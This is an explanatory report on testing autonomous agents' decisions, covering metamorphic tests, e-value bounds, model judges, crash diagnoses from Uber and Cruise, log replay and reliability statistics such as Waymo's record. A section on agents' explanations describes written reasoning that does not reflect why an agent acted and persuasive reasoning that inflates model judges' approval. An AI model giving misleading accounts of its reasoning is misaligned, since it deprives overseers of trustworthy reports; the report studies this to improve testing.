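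In both experiments people decided what counted as easier. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) automated this step for planning problems in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*. Their program analyses the rules of a problem and computes a number D(s, t). The best plan from t needs at least D(s, t) fewer units of effort than the best plan from s. Suppose the policy uses 20 units from s, and D(s, t) = 3. The best plan from t then needs at most 17. If the policy uses 18 there, t is a bug, even though the policy did better than it had from s. If D(s, t) is negative, say −2, then t may be up to 2 units harder than s, and the tester can flag it only if the policy uses more than 22.

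These comparisons are fast, but how much they find depends on the problem. Without searching for new plans, the better of the two automatic methods in each problem flagged 52.7% of the tested states in satellite scheduling and 10.8% in storage. A conventional search for better plans flagged 54.5% and 32.6%. Eisenhut and colleagues then combined the two approaches, using each better plan to tighten the limits for related states, and flagged 58.1% and 32.6%. The combination was the strongest or nearly the strongest oracle in almost every problem they tried.

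Comparisons that use only the policy's own runs can flag t only if the policy wastes more from t than from s, so a robot that wastes exactly five minutes on every job passes all of them. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a policy is good, but failing one is strong evidence that it is bad, provided that the relation between the two cases holds and the measurements are accurate.

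### A detour that shortened the journey

In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for agents that complete their task but take too long. They tested four navigation models in AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors, by asking each model to find an object such as a pillow. They then changed the task in a way that shouldn't make it shorter and ran it again. One agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 after they added an intermediate goal.

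| Change in the second run | Tests in which the second run was shorter |
|---|---|
| The agent first heads for a different object | 33.6% |
| A different action replaces the one halfway through | 20.3% |
| The camera has a narrower field of view | 36.9% |
| The room has different materials or lighting | 37.0% |

The four new relations found violations in 31.9% of tests on average. The fairest comparison is with the best of the six earlier methods that Wu and colleagues tried, which found violations in 27.3%. The paper's introduction instead gives 5.7% for earlier methods, which makes the new approach look more than five times as effective. That figure is the average of only four of the six methods. It leaves out the best one and another, at 20.3%, that also used metamorphic relations. The average for all six is 11.7%. Part of the new relations' lead over the best earlier method comes from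 a filter that picks the most varied changes to try. Without the filter, they averaged 27.6%, practically the same as that method.

Whether a violation proves that an agent decided badly depends on what the agent knew. If a planner has a complete map, one violation is proof. The 113-step route was available from the beginning, so a planner that chose 367 steps chose badly. But these agents were searching for objects they couldn't yet see. Suppose a pillow is equally likely to be in a room 50 steps to the left or one 50 steps to the right. An agent that tries the left first and finds nothing has to walk back and then on to the other room, for a total of 150 steps. If a tester's detour sends it to the right first, it needs only 50. The second run is much shorter, although both choices were equally good given what the agent knew.

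Wu and colleagues' procedure runs each version once and counts a violation if the second run is shorter, even by one step. If a change had no real effect and the lengths of the two runs varied independently, the second would be shorter almost half the time. We therefore can't read the 31.9% as the share of tests in which the agent decided badly. Luck can also produce large reductions, such as the two-thirds reduction in the pillow example.

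A tester can deal with luck by repeating the comparison in many homes and averaging the results. If a forced detour shortens the search on average, a policy that always made the detour would do better with the same information, so the original policy has a bug. Tests with different lighting need more care because the lighting can change how easy the target is to see. In one test, an agent took 149 steps to find a bed in bright light and 44 in dimmer light. Wu and colleagues explain that the bed stood out more clearly from its surroundings in the dimmer room, so the longer run may show a weakness in perception instead of a poor choice of route.

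Wu and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps can also overlook important differences between plans. A plan with fewer steps may use more energy, and in healthcare, safety may be more important than speed.

### Counting correct decisions from noisy experiments

Sometimes a tester has neither a simulator nor a harder version of the case. For example, when a coding agent changes a live website, the tester can learn whether the change helped only by showing the old and new versions to samples of users. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* proposes a way to estimate what share of such decisions were correct without observing the correct answer for any of them.

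The method relies on *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number that measures the evidence against a claim and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. One can think of it as the payout when a tester bets one unit against the claim, at odds that can't make money on average if the claim is true. If the bet pays out 20 units, either the claim is false or something has happened that had at most a 1 in 20 chance.

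Take the claim that a new version of a web page is at least as good as the old one at getting users to complete a purchase. The tester shows each version to one user at a time and compares them in pairs. If only the user of the old version buys, the tester multiplies the stake by 2.25. If only the user of the new version buys, the tester multiplies it by 0.25, and if both or neither buy, by 0.75. When each version succeeds half the time, the average multiplier is

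(2.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 4 = 1.

For any other success rates that agree with the claim, the average is no higher, so the product of the multipliers is an e-value.

Suppose an agent makes five changes. For the first, two pairs favour the new version, which gives an e-value of 0.25² ≈ 0.06. For the second, one pair favours each version, for an e-value of 0.56. One, two and three pairs favour the old version for the remaining three changes, and their e-values are 2.25, 5.06 and 11.39. With M decisions, a simple upper bound on the share of correct ones is

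U = (1/M) × [max(2 − e₁, 0) + … + max(2 − e_M, 0)].

In this example, the formula gives (1.94 + 1.44 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 ≈ 0.68. The formula works because a correct change has an e-value that averages at most 1, so its term averages at least 1. An incorrect change's term is at least 0, so the sum averages at least the number of correct changes. Some terms exceed 1 to make up for correct changes that drop out by chance.

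The phrase "on average" is important. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the bound averages at least as much as the true share, but in any single case it may be too low. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* also constructs confidence sets, which contain the true share with a stated probability. In a simple version, the tester considers every possible pattern of correct and incorrect decisions and averages the evidence against each pattern. For 90% confidence, the tester discards the patterns whose average reaches 10. The average against the pattern in which all five changes were correct is only

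(0.06 + 0.56 + 2.25 + 5.06 + 11.39) / 5 ≈ 3.9,

so it remains possible. In fact no pattern reaches 10, and the confidence set includes every share from zero to 100%. If five pairs instead of three had favoured the old version of the last page, its e-value would be about 57.7. Every pattern that counts that change as correct would then average at least 11.5, and the tester could conclude with 90% confidence that at most four of the five changes were correct.

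E-values suit agents because they stay valid when a tester stops as soon as the evidence seems strong enough, and when later decisions depend on the results of earlier ones. Either can make ordinary significance tests invalid. In a case study, two Claude models, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5, each proposed up to 50 changes to make the Python library NetworkX run faster. A change counted as correct if it reduced the average running time by at least a set percentage. At a threshold of 5%, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct changes was about 15% for Opus, and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 11%. This suggests that Opus made useful changes more often, but both bounds hold only on average and come from one software library.

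The method is also more lenient than Steinmetz and colleagues' definition, because it counts a change as correct if it improves on the previous version by the required amount, even if the agent overlooked a much better one. It is harsher on sensible proposals that turn out to slow the program, which count as incorrect even if the agent had no way of knowing they would.

### Expert panels and model judges

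When no experiment is possible, a tester can ask a panel of experts to compare the agent's choice with an alternative and say which they prefer. The experts can do this without knowing the best decision. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, students rated the same decision lower when they were told it had turned out badly, so a panel should see only the information the agent had when it chose.

Experts are slow and expensive, so many developers now use a language model as the judge. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) measured how well one such judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with people. Two automated systems had each designed an evaluation for the same agent. In each of 40 comparisons, the judge said which design was better on each of five criteria. Three experts made the same comparisons without knowing which system had produced which design.

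The judge picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of the 40 cases. It agreed on 75% of the 200 separate judgements. Agreement was 97.5% on whether an evaluation measured relevant things but only 50% on the quality of its plan. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 50% agreement to the question being subjective, though the experts agreed closely with one another overall.

The high score for overall winners is less impressive than it looks, because the experts preferred the same one of the two systems in 79.5% of their judgements. A judge that always named that system, without reading anything, would have agreed with the experts' individual judgements more often than Claude did. The study also concerns the design of evaluations, so it is only indirect evidence of how well a model would judge an agent's choice of action.

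Even an accurate judge can give a misleading total. Suppose it recognises 90% of correct decisions and 90% of incorrect ones. If an agent decides correctly 95% of the time, the judge will approve

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

of its decisions. Judging ten thousand more decisions would give a more precise estimate of 86%, which is the wrong number. Errors that differ between agents can even reverse a ranking. An agent that is right 80% of the time would get an approval rate of 74% from this judge. Now take an agent that is right only 70% of the time but explains its mistakes so persuasively that the judge accepts half of them. Its approval rate would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and it would come out ahead.

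Statisticians can correct for such errors if they know the right answers for a sample of the decisions, which lets them estimate how often the judge is wrong. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* points out that this doesn't work when nobody knows any of the right answers. An expert panel can provide them only to the extent that the experts are right, and three experts who agree closely may still share a mistake. If a simulator is available, a tester can ask the panel which action it would have preferred, simulate that action many times and compare the results with those of the agent's action. If the panel's action does better using only the information that the agent had, the tester has found a better plan and no longer needs to rely on the panel's opinion.

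## How can a tester find out why a decision went wrong?

A tester who finds a better plan has proved that the agent chose badly, but the maker still doesn't know what to repair. If a delivery robot heads for a closed bridge, it may have misread the sign or read it correctly and ignored it, and its behaviour looks the same either way.

### What the result of a mission leaves out

In black-box testing, testers supply inputs and watch what the system does, without examining how it decides. Sparrow and colleagues argue that black-box tests that measure only mission outcomes can't establish that an autonomous system's decisions are dependable. Testers can't draw a trustworthy sample of situations, so they can learn little from a record of successful missions about how the system will do in other situations. They learn more by finding out why it succeeded. A robot that crossed the bridge because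 it read the sign will probably cope with the same sign elsewhere, but a robot that always takes the bridge and happened to find it open won't.

Software engineers already look inside programs during white-box testing so that their tests cover more of the code. Sparrow and colleagues instead want testers to look inside so that they can judge a system that tests can never fully cover.

One of their examples is a radar system that alerts a human operator to threats. Suppose the operator keeps missing one type of threat. The radar may not detect it, or the software may detect it but classify it wrongly. The software may also conclude that the threat doesn't merit an alert, or choose an ineffective way of giving one. Or the alert may be fine, but the operator overlooks it. The number of missed threats could be the same in all five cases.

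Agents with different defects can fail equally often. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately broken agents in a simple game where an agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. One agent had no information about where the lava was. Another had the information but no penalty for stepping in it, and a third had both defects. On tasks that had a solution, all three failed about 2,138 times in each batch of 10,000 generated tasks. The first agent needs better information and the second needs a different objective, but a tester couldn't tell this from their failure counts.

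### Locating the fault

To separate flawed perception from poor reasoning, a tester has to compare what the machine perceived with what it should have perceived from the same sensor signals. If the delivery robot records an open bridge as closed, its perception is at fault. The fault is in its reasoning if it records that the bridge will be open for the next 15 minutes but concludes that it can't cross in time, when crossing takes only five. This comparison is difficult, according to Sparrow and colleagues, because a machine's world model rarely resembles a person's. The model also only has to contain what the mission requires, so a robot that never uses the colour of passing cars has made no error by not recording it.

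Testers need another comparison to tell poor reasoning from a bad choice. For example, the robot might be carrying urgent medicine and correctly work out that the bridge will close before it arrives, but take the bridge route anyway. In that case it reasoned correctly but chose against its goal. If testers can write to the world model as well as read it, they can replace the robot's conclusions with correct ones and run the selection step again. If the choice is still bad, that points to a fault in selection.

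This works only if the system has separate stages. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of AI don't divide cleanly into perception, reasoning and selection. A single neural network that turns camera images into steering commands may have no intermediate conclusion that a tester can read or replace.

A world model can also be correct but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues describe a vehicle that uses the grip of its wheels to decide how to brake. Even if everything it records is true, it may brake poorly on ice because it has no data on temperature, recent weather or the road surface. The level of detail also matters. Knowing that it has rained within the last week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour. Developers need to discover such gaps early because fixing them may require another sensor.

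For learned components, testers must also distinguish a bad algorithm from bad training data. If all the cats in a classifier's training pictures are house cats or tigers, it will probably do badly on cougars, even if its design and code are correct. Rare events make the cause harder to find. Developers often repeat the few examples they have during training, so every test set looks alike. This makes the usual check, holding back part of the data for testing, much less useful. Testers may have to retrain the system with different algorithms and samples to see which change helps.

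### Endure, trade off or fix

Developers may not be able to fix a problem even when testers have correctly diagnosed it. Sparrow and colleagues sort shortfalls into those that developers can fix, those they can reduce only by making something else worse, and those they must accept. A Doppler radar, which detects movement, provides an example of each. It should easily detect a fast vehicle against a stationary background, so if it doesn't, the implementation is faulty and engineers can fix it. With slow vehicles, wind can cause false alarms even when the radar works properly. Raising the detection threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more real targets, so somebody has to decide which mix of errors is preferable. A stationary vehicle may look exactly like its background to the radar, and there may be no design that can detect it within the limits on size, weight and power.

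For many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which of these categories a problem belongs to, so developers may spend months trying to fix one that they can only trade off against another. Such trade-offs can have serious consequences. The radar in Tesla's driver-assistance system gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers had the system ignore stationary objects and relied on the driver to avoid real obstacles. In two incidents, a Tesla using the system ran into a stationary fire engine at 60 mph.

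### The Uber crash, second by second

Sparrow and colleagues suggested four possible explanations for the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 before investigators had finished their work. They considered misidentification, a wrong prediction, reliance on the safety driver, and the possibility that the car misjudged where the pedestrian was on the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed the car's changing perception of the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

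| Seconds before impact | Car's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
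| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The car's perception was clearly flawed, since it never labelled her a pedestrian, and this made its world model incorrect. But a wrong label need not have been fatal, because her successive positions would have shown that something was moving towards the car's lane. Whenever the label changed, however, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which left the world model incomplete. It therefore treated a newly labelled bicycle as stationary, and then assumed that it would follow its lane, as bicycles usually do.

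The right label would not have fully solved the problem either, because the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from their movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The car's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard or let the safety driver act, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause needless, extreme manoeuvres. It didn't alert the driver during that second. By then, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. When a collision was unavoidable within that limit, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

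A rough calculation indicates what this rule cost. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began, travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Steady braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. This ignores the time that brakes take to build up force and a separate limit on how abruptly the software could apply them, so the real reduction would have been smaller.

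Three of the four explanations therefore held in some form. The car misidentified the pedestrian, although Sparrow and colleagues had imagined it mistaking her for a plastic bag, which it did not do. It also mispredicted her path, but its error was to assume that she would stay out of its way, rather than that she would already have crossed. For the last 1.2 seconds, it recognised the danger and relied on the driver. The recorded sequence contains no sign that it misjudged where she was. The explanations were also less mutually exclusive than they had seemed in 2018, because the perception error led to a bad prediction, which left too little time for a good choice.

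The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, so the software's decisions explain only part of the crash. But the crash also shows the weakness of mission-level evidence. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure on the fatal trip.

Uber fixed two faults by making the software keep an object's history when its label changes and allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. Suppressing the brakes, however, was a trade-off between false alarms and slow reactions. Uber removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before the crash. The trade-off may return at higher speeds. Some misidentification will remain, since the NTSB considers identifying objects a challenge for any automated driving system.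 The NTSB therefore wanted additional layers of protection, such as the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during tests.

Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. This supports the diagnosis, but the new version differed from the old one in several ways. To learn which change was sufficient, a tester would have to add the changes to the old software one at a time.

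### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise designed its cars to limit risk after a collision, usually by pulling out of traffic but sometimes by staying put. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the software misclassified the collision with the pedestrian as a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. Pulling over may be sensible after a minor side impact, but not with a person under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car had its own location wrong and didn't recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

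By this account, the car made a reasonable choice based on a false picture of the situation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the events from the external investigation that Cruise commissioned, is more critical. The car tracked the pedestrian until after the Nissan hit her, a few feet away, and then lost track of her. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman argues that with such a recent history, the car should at least have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Like the robot that could have checked the bridge without losing time, the car could have found out more with little delay before it moved.

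The software had also made earlier errors. Its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision almost two seconds before it happened, but it didn't account for the possibility that the two might collide. When the pedestrian later entered the Cruise car's lane, immediate braking would have avoided contact, but the car didn't send its braking command for about half a second.

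The car stopped dragging her because her trapped body made a wheel slip, which triggered a degraded driving mode. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A tester who knew only that the car had ended the manoeuvre early might wrongly conclude that it had recognised a person.

Cruise's update would have kept the car stationary. In its report, Cruise describes the fault as one that could occur with a pedestrian low on the ground, but Koopman finds that the pedestrian in this accident was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. Engineers who tested the repair in only one of these situations could miss a problem in the other. Road tests would help little because Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

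### When no agent could have succeeded

Sometimes an agent fails because of its environment. A warehouse robot that doesn't deliver a package may have a poor policy, or a pallet may be blocking the only path. Mehta and colleagues built a tool called AIProbe to tell these cases apart without access to the agent's internals. It varies the surroundings and the task, then runs a separate planner that searches for any safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. AIProbe attributes a failure to the agent if the planner finds such a sequence, and to the environment if none exists.

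In the lava game, an average of 6,815 of every 10,000 generated tasks were impossible. The agent with a correct model completed all the others, so its raw failure rate of 68% came entirely from impossible tasks, and further training couldn't have reduced it.

The method depends on the planner finishing its search. In the video game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, even with an hour and a half for each. The method also requires a simulator in which the same actions always have the same result, so Mehta and colleagues couldn't attribute failures in a simulation of a walking robot. Because the planner can try actions in the simulator before settling on a plan, it may find a safe route that the agent couldn't have known about. Like the definition of a policy bug, the comparison is fair only if the agent had enough information to do better.

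Blaming the agent is also a coarse diagnosis, as the three identical lava scores show. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, agents with deliberately flawed models made fewer errors than the original, about 96 to 125 per batch, against 263. The flaws made them fly faster, which happened to help them avoid collisions.

### Finding the step in an agent's log

A language-model agent produces a log of prompts, tool calls and messages, so testers can see far more of its activity than they could with the Uber car. They can compare the logs of repeated runs to learn which memories, plans and tools were in use when the behaviour changed. But Richard and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't establish which of them caused the change. To find the cause, testers have to change something and run the agent again.

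Record-and-replay tools store every response that the agent received from outside, including search results and tool outputs, so that testers can repeat a run in isolation. Suppose an agent fails a 12-step task. The tester restarts it many times from each point in the log and measures how often it goes on to succeed. It succeeds in 78% of runs restarted after step 3, 30% after step 4, and none after step 11, where the error message appeared. The largest drop is at step 4, long before anything visibly went wrong. With 50 runs from each point, the standard error of the drop from 78% to 30% is

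√(0.78 × 0.22/50 + 0.30 × 0.70/50) ≈ 0.09,

so a drop of 0.48 is very unlikely to be chance.

Step 4 may still have been a reasonable decision if the agent made a sensible query and received a misleading answer. To find out, the tester goes back to the moment before step 4, forces a different action and compares the success rates. If a run contains two independent errors, correcting either one alone may not make it succeed, and then no single step is the cause. Replay also becomes less reliable once the agent takes a new action, because the recording contains no response to it. Richard and colleagues note that a successful replay reproduces the recorded configuration, not the whole deployed system.

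An agent's memory needs a separate test, in which the tester holds the task and tools constant, changes what the agent remembers and checks whether its choices change. Dabas and colleagues (2026), whose work Richard and colleagues cite, compared the agent with a version that had no memory, so they could attribute changes in behaviour to what the agent had accumulated. Nakayashiki similarly replaced a misleading lesson with an irrelevant note. To trace a choice to a particular memory in a deployed system, the tester also needs a record of where that memory came from, made when the agent stored it, but developers rarely keep such records.

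When several agents work together, the tester must also find out which one made the error. Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of such groups into 14 types, covering poor specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the work. They also built a language-model tool that labels these types in a log. Richard and colleagues suggest planting known faults of these types in the messages between agents to track how errors spread. Because the tester knows where the planted faults are, they could also be used to test tools meant to find the source of a failure. Testers would need to compare a tool's score with random guessing, which in a log with four agents and 40 steps names the right agent 25% of the time but the right step only 2.5% of the time.

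### Can testers trust the agent's own explanation?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not show why they acted. The model generates it just as it generates its answers, and a plausible reason may have had no influence on the choice.

Persuasive reasoning can also mislead whoever grades the run. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which Khalifa and colleagues (2026) altered agents' written reasoning but left their actions unchanged. This raised the false-positive rate of language models acting as judges by up to 90%. Lù and colleagues (2025) compared such judges with expert annotations of agents' runs and found that no judge did well on every type of task. Richard and colleagues conclude that model judges are better suited to exploring and sorting runs than to certifying a system.

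A tester can check a stated reason by changing the facts it refers to. Suppose a coding agent writes that it rejected a software library for being slow. The tester reruns the decision with benchmark results in which the library is fast. If the agent still rejects it about as often, speed probably didn't drive the choice. The tester can also look for influences the agent left out, for example by adding a note that the user's manager dislikes the library. If the agent now rejects the library more often but never mentions the note, its explanation is incomplete. Both checks need repeated runs, because the agent's choices can vary even when nothing has changed. They can also only reveal influences the tester has thought to vary.

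## How many tests would show that bad decisions are rare?

A diagnosis explains one bad decision, but anyone choosing whether to use the agent also needs to know how often it makes such decisions. People might tolerate a delivery robot that misreads a bridge sign once in a million trips, but not one that does so once in a hundred. Either robot would probably complete 50 test trips without an error.

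### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose that a robot makes a dangerous decision on a fraction p of its trips, and that the trips are independent. Its chance of completing n trips without a dangerous decision is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a tester needs a clean record so long that a robot with a rate of p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

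(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that a robot makes fewer than one dangerous decision per thousand trips, testers therefore need about 3,000 trips with no dangerous decisions.

A robot's true failure rate must be well below the target for it to pass reliably. A robot with half the target rate will still fail the test 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target rate will fail 26% of the time. Testers can allow a failure or two, but the test then needs more trips, about 4.7/p for one failure and 6.3/p for two.

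Showing that failures are very rare can take impractically long. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a catastrophe, which is about 340,000 years for one agent or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

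Butler and Finelli made the general argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered avoiding such long tests by building several versions of a program, measuring a modest failure rate for each and multiplying the rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and a tester can't confirm that without a test about as long as the one this method was meant to replace. Agents built on language models can have the same problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would make a group of them look much safer than it is.

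### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they started from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate at the time. Dividing three by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

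Even then, the tester would have shown only that the cars are no worse than the average driver. Showing an improvement takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that it would take five billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, we would expect about 55 deaths with human drivers and about 44 with a fleet that is 20% safer. The fleet's count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √44 ≈ 6.6, so the expected gap of 11 deaths is about 1.65 standard deviations. That is barely enough for 95% confidence, and in about half of such trials chance would make the gap too small.

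*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that calculations of this kind use a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few deaths. It proposes another method for records with up to ten fatal crashes. Better statistics can make the answer more accurate but can't make up for too few miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

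### What 271 million driverless miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven almost that far, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties, using police records and official mileage. The comparison excludes motorways, counts crashes regardless of fault and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

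The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. At the time, companies had to report even incidents too trivial for a human driver to mention, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. They found 64 such crashes involving Waymo's cars in driverless operation. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates per million miles.

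| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60% to 76% |

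The intervals in the table come from a calculation that treats the human rates as exact. In the first row, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had three. If crashes occur independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%.

Error can also come from the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in these crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers and old cars. To account for the old cars, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles compared Waymo with people driving recent models, and still found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. There is no similar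 comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

The IIHS results vary more between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. That agreement is good evidence that the cars avoid most of the crashes that hurt people on the streets where they operate, which are all urban roads that the company mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

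Waymo's driving record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect human drivers to have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with none would only now be reaching the 95% threshold. That rate is also a national average, which includes country roads and motorways. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, and it counts them together with serious injuries. Inferring a reduction in deaths from that category requires assuming that a serious crash involving a driverless car is about as likely to kill as one between human drivers.

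Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But these are all crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake, such as the Cruise car's decision to pull over with a pedestrian underneath it.

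The miles also come from many versions of the software. In their first 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, they were in about 46, or 0.23 per million. Some of this fall may come from new cities or changes in how Waymo counts, but if the software improved that much, the pooled rate overstates the latest version's crash rate. After an update that made the software worse, the pooled rate would understate it.

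Other companies' crash rates are unknown. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither company published its mileage, so the counts can't show which fleet was safer.

### Tests drawn from the wrong conditions

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the conditions in which the agent will be used. A taxi fleet already in service meets this assumption for the cities where it now operates, but a prototype on a test track doesn't, and the resulting error can be large.

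Suppose the delivery robot makes a dangerous decision on 10% of trips in fog and never otherwise. Fog occurs on 2% of real trips but only 0.2% of test trips, because the testers prefer to work in good weather. The robot's real failure rate is 0.02 × 0.1 = 1 in 500, while its rate in testing is 1 in 5,000. It has a 55% chance of completing 3,000 test trips without a dangerous decision. If it did, the testers would announce with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is twice that.

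Testers can allow for the mismatch between testing and use if they can put an upper limit on it. If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing, and the required number of clean trips rises from 3/p to 3w/p. With w = 10, the robot would need 30,000 trips instead of 3,000. Simulations that concentrate on dangerous situations can greatly reduce the number of tests, but testers still have to know how common those situations are in use to calculate the failure rate. No value of w is large enough if a situation occurs in use but never in testing.

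Estimating w is especially hard for agents built on language models. Reliability engineers normally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to these agents, which may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. There is no fixed distribution of demands over which to calculate a failure rate.

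### Starting from partial confidence

Testers usually have evidence about an agent beyond its test record. They may have reviewed its design, proved parts of it correct or simulated millions of trips. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it requires a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, so testers have to invent some of it. When failures are rare, the invented details can determine the answer.

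Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires much less. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the robot's failure rate is no higher than ε = 1 in 10,000, and has no other opinion. The target is a rate of at most p* = 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior places the probability θ exactly at ε, because among the rates the assessor believes in, that is the one least likely to give a clean record. It places the remaining probability just above p*, because of all the rates that miss the target, that is the one most likely to give a clean record. After n clean trips, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

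θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ].

An assessor who starts out 50% confident (θ = 50%) reaches 95% confidence after about 3,270 trips, slightly more than the 3,000 from the simple rule. One who starts at 90% needs 830 trips, and one who starts at 10% needs 5,710.

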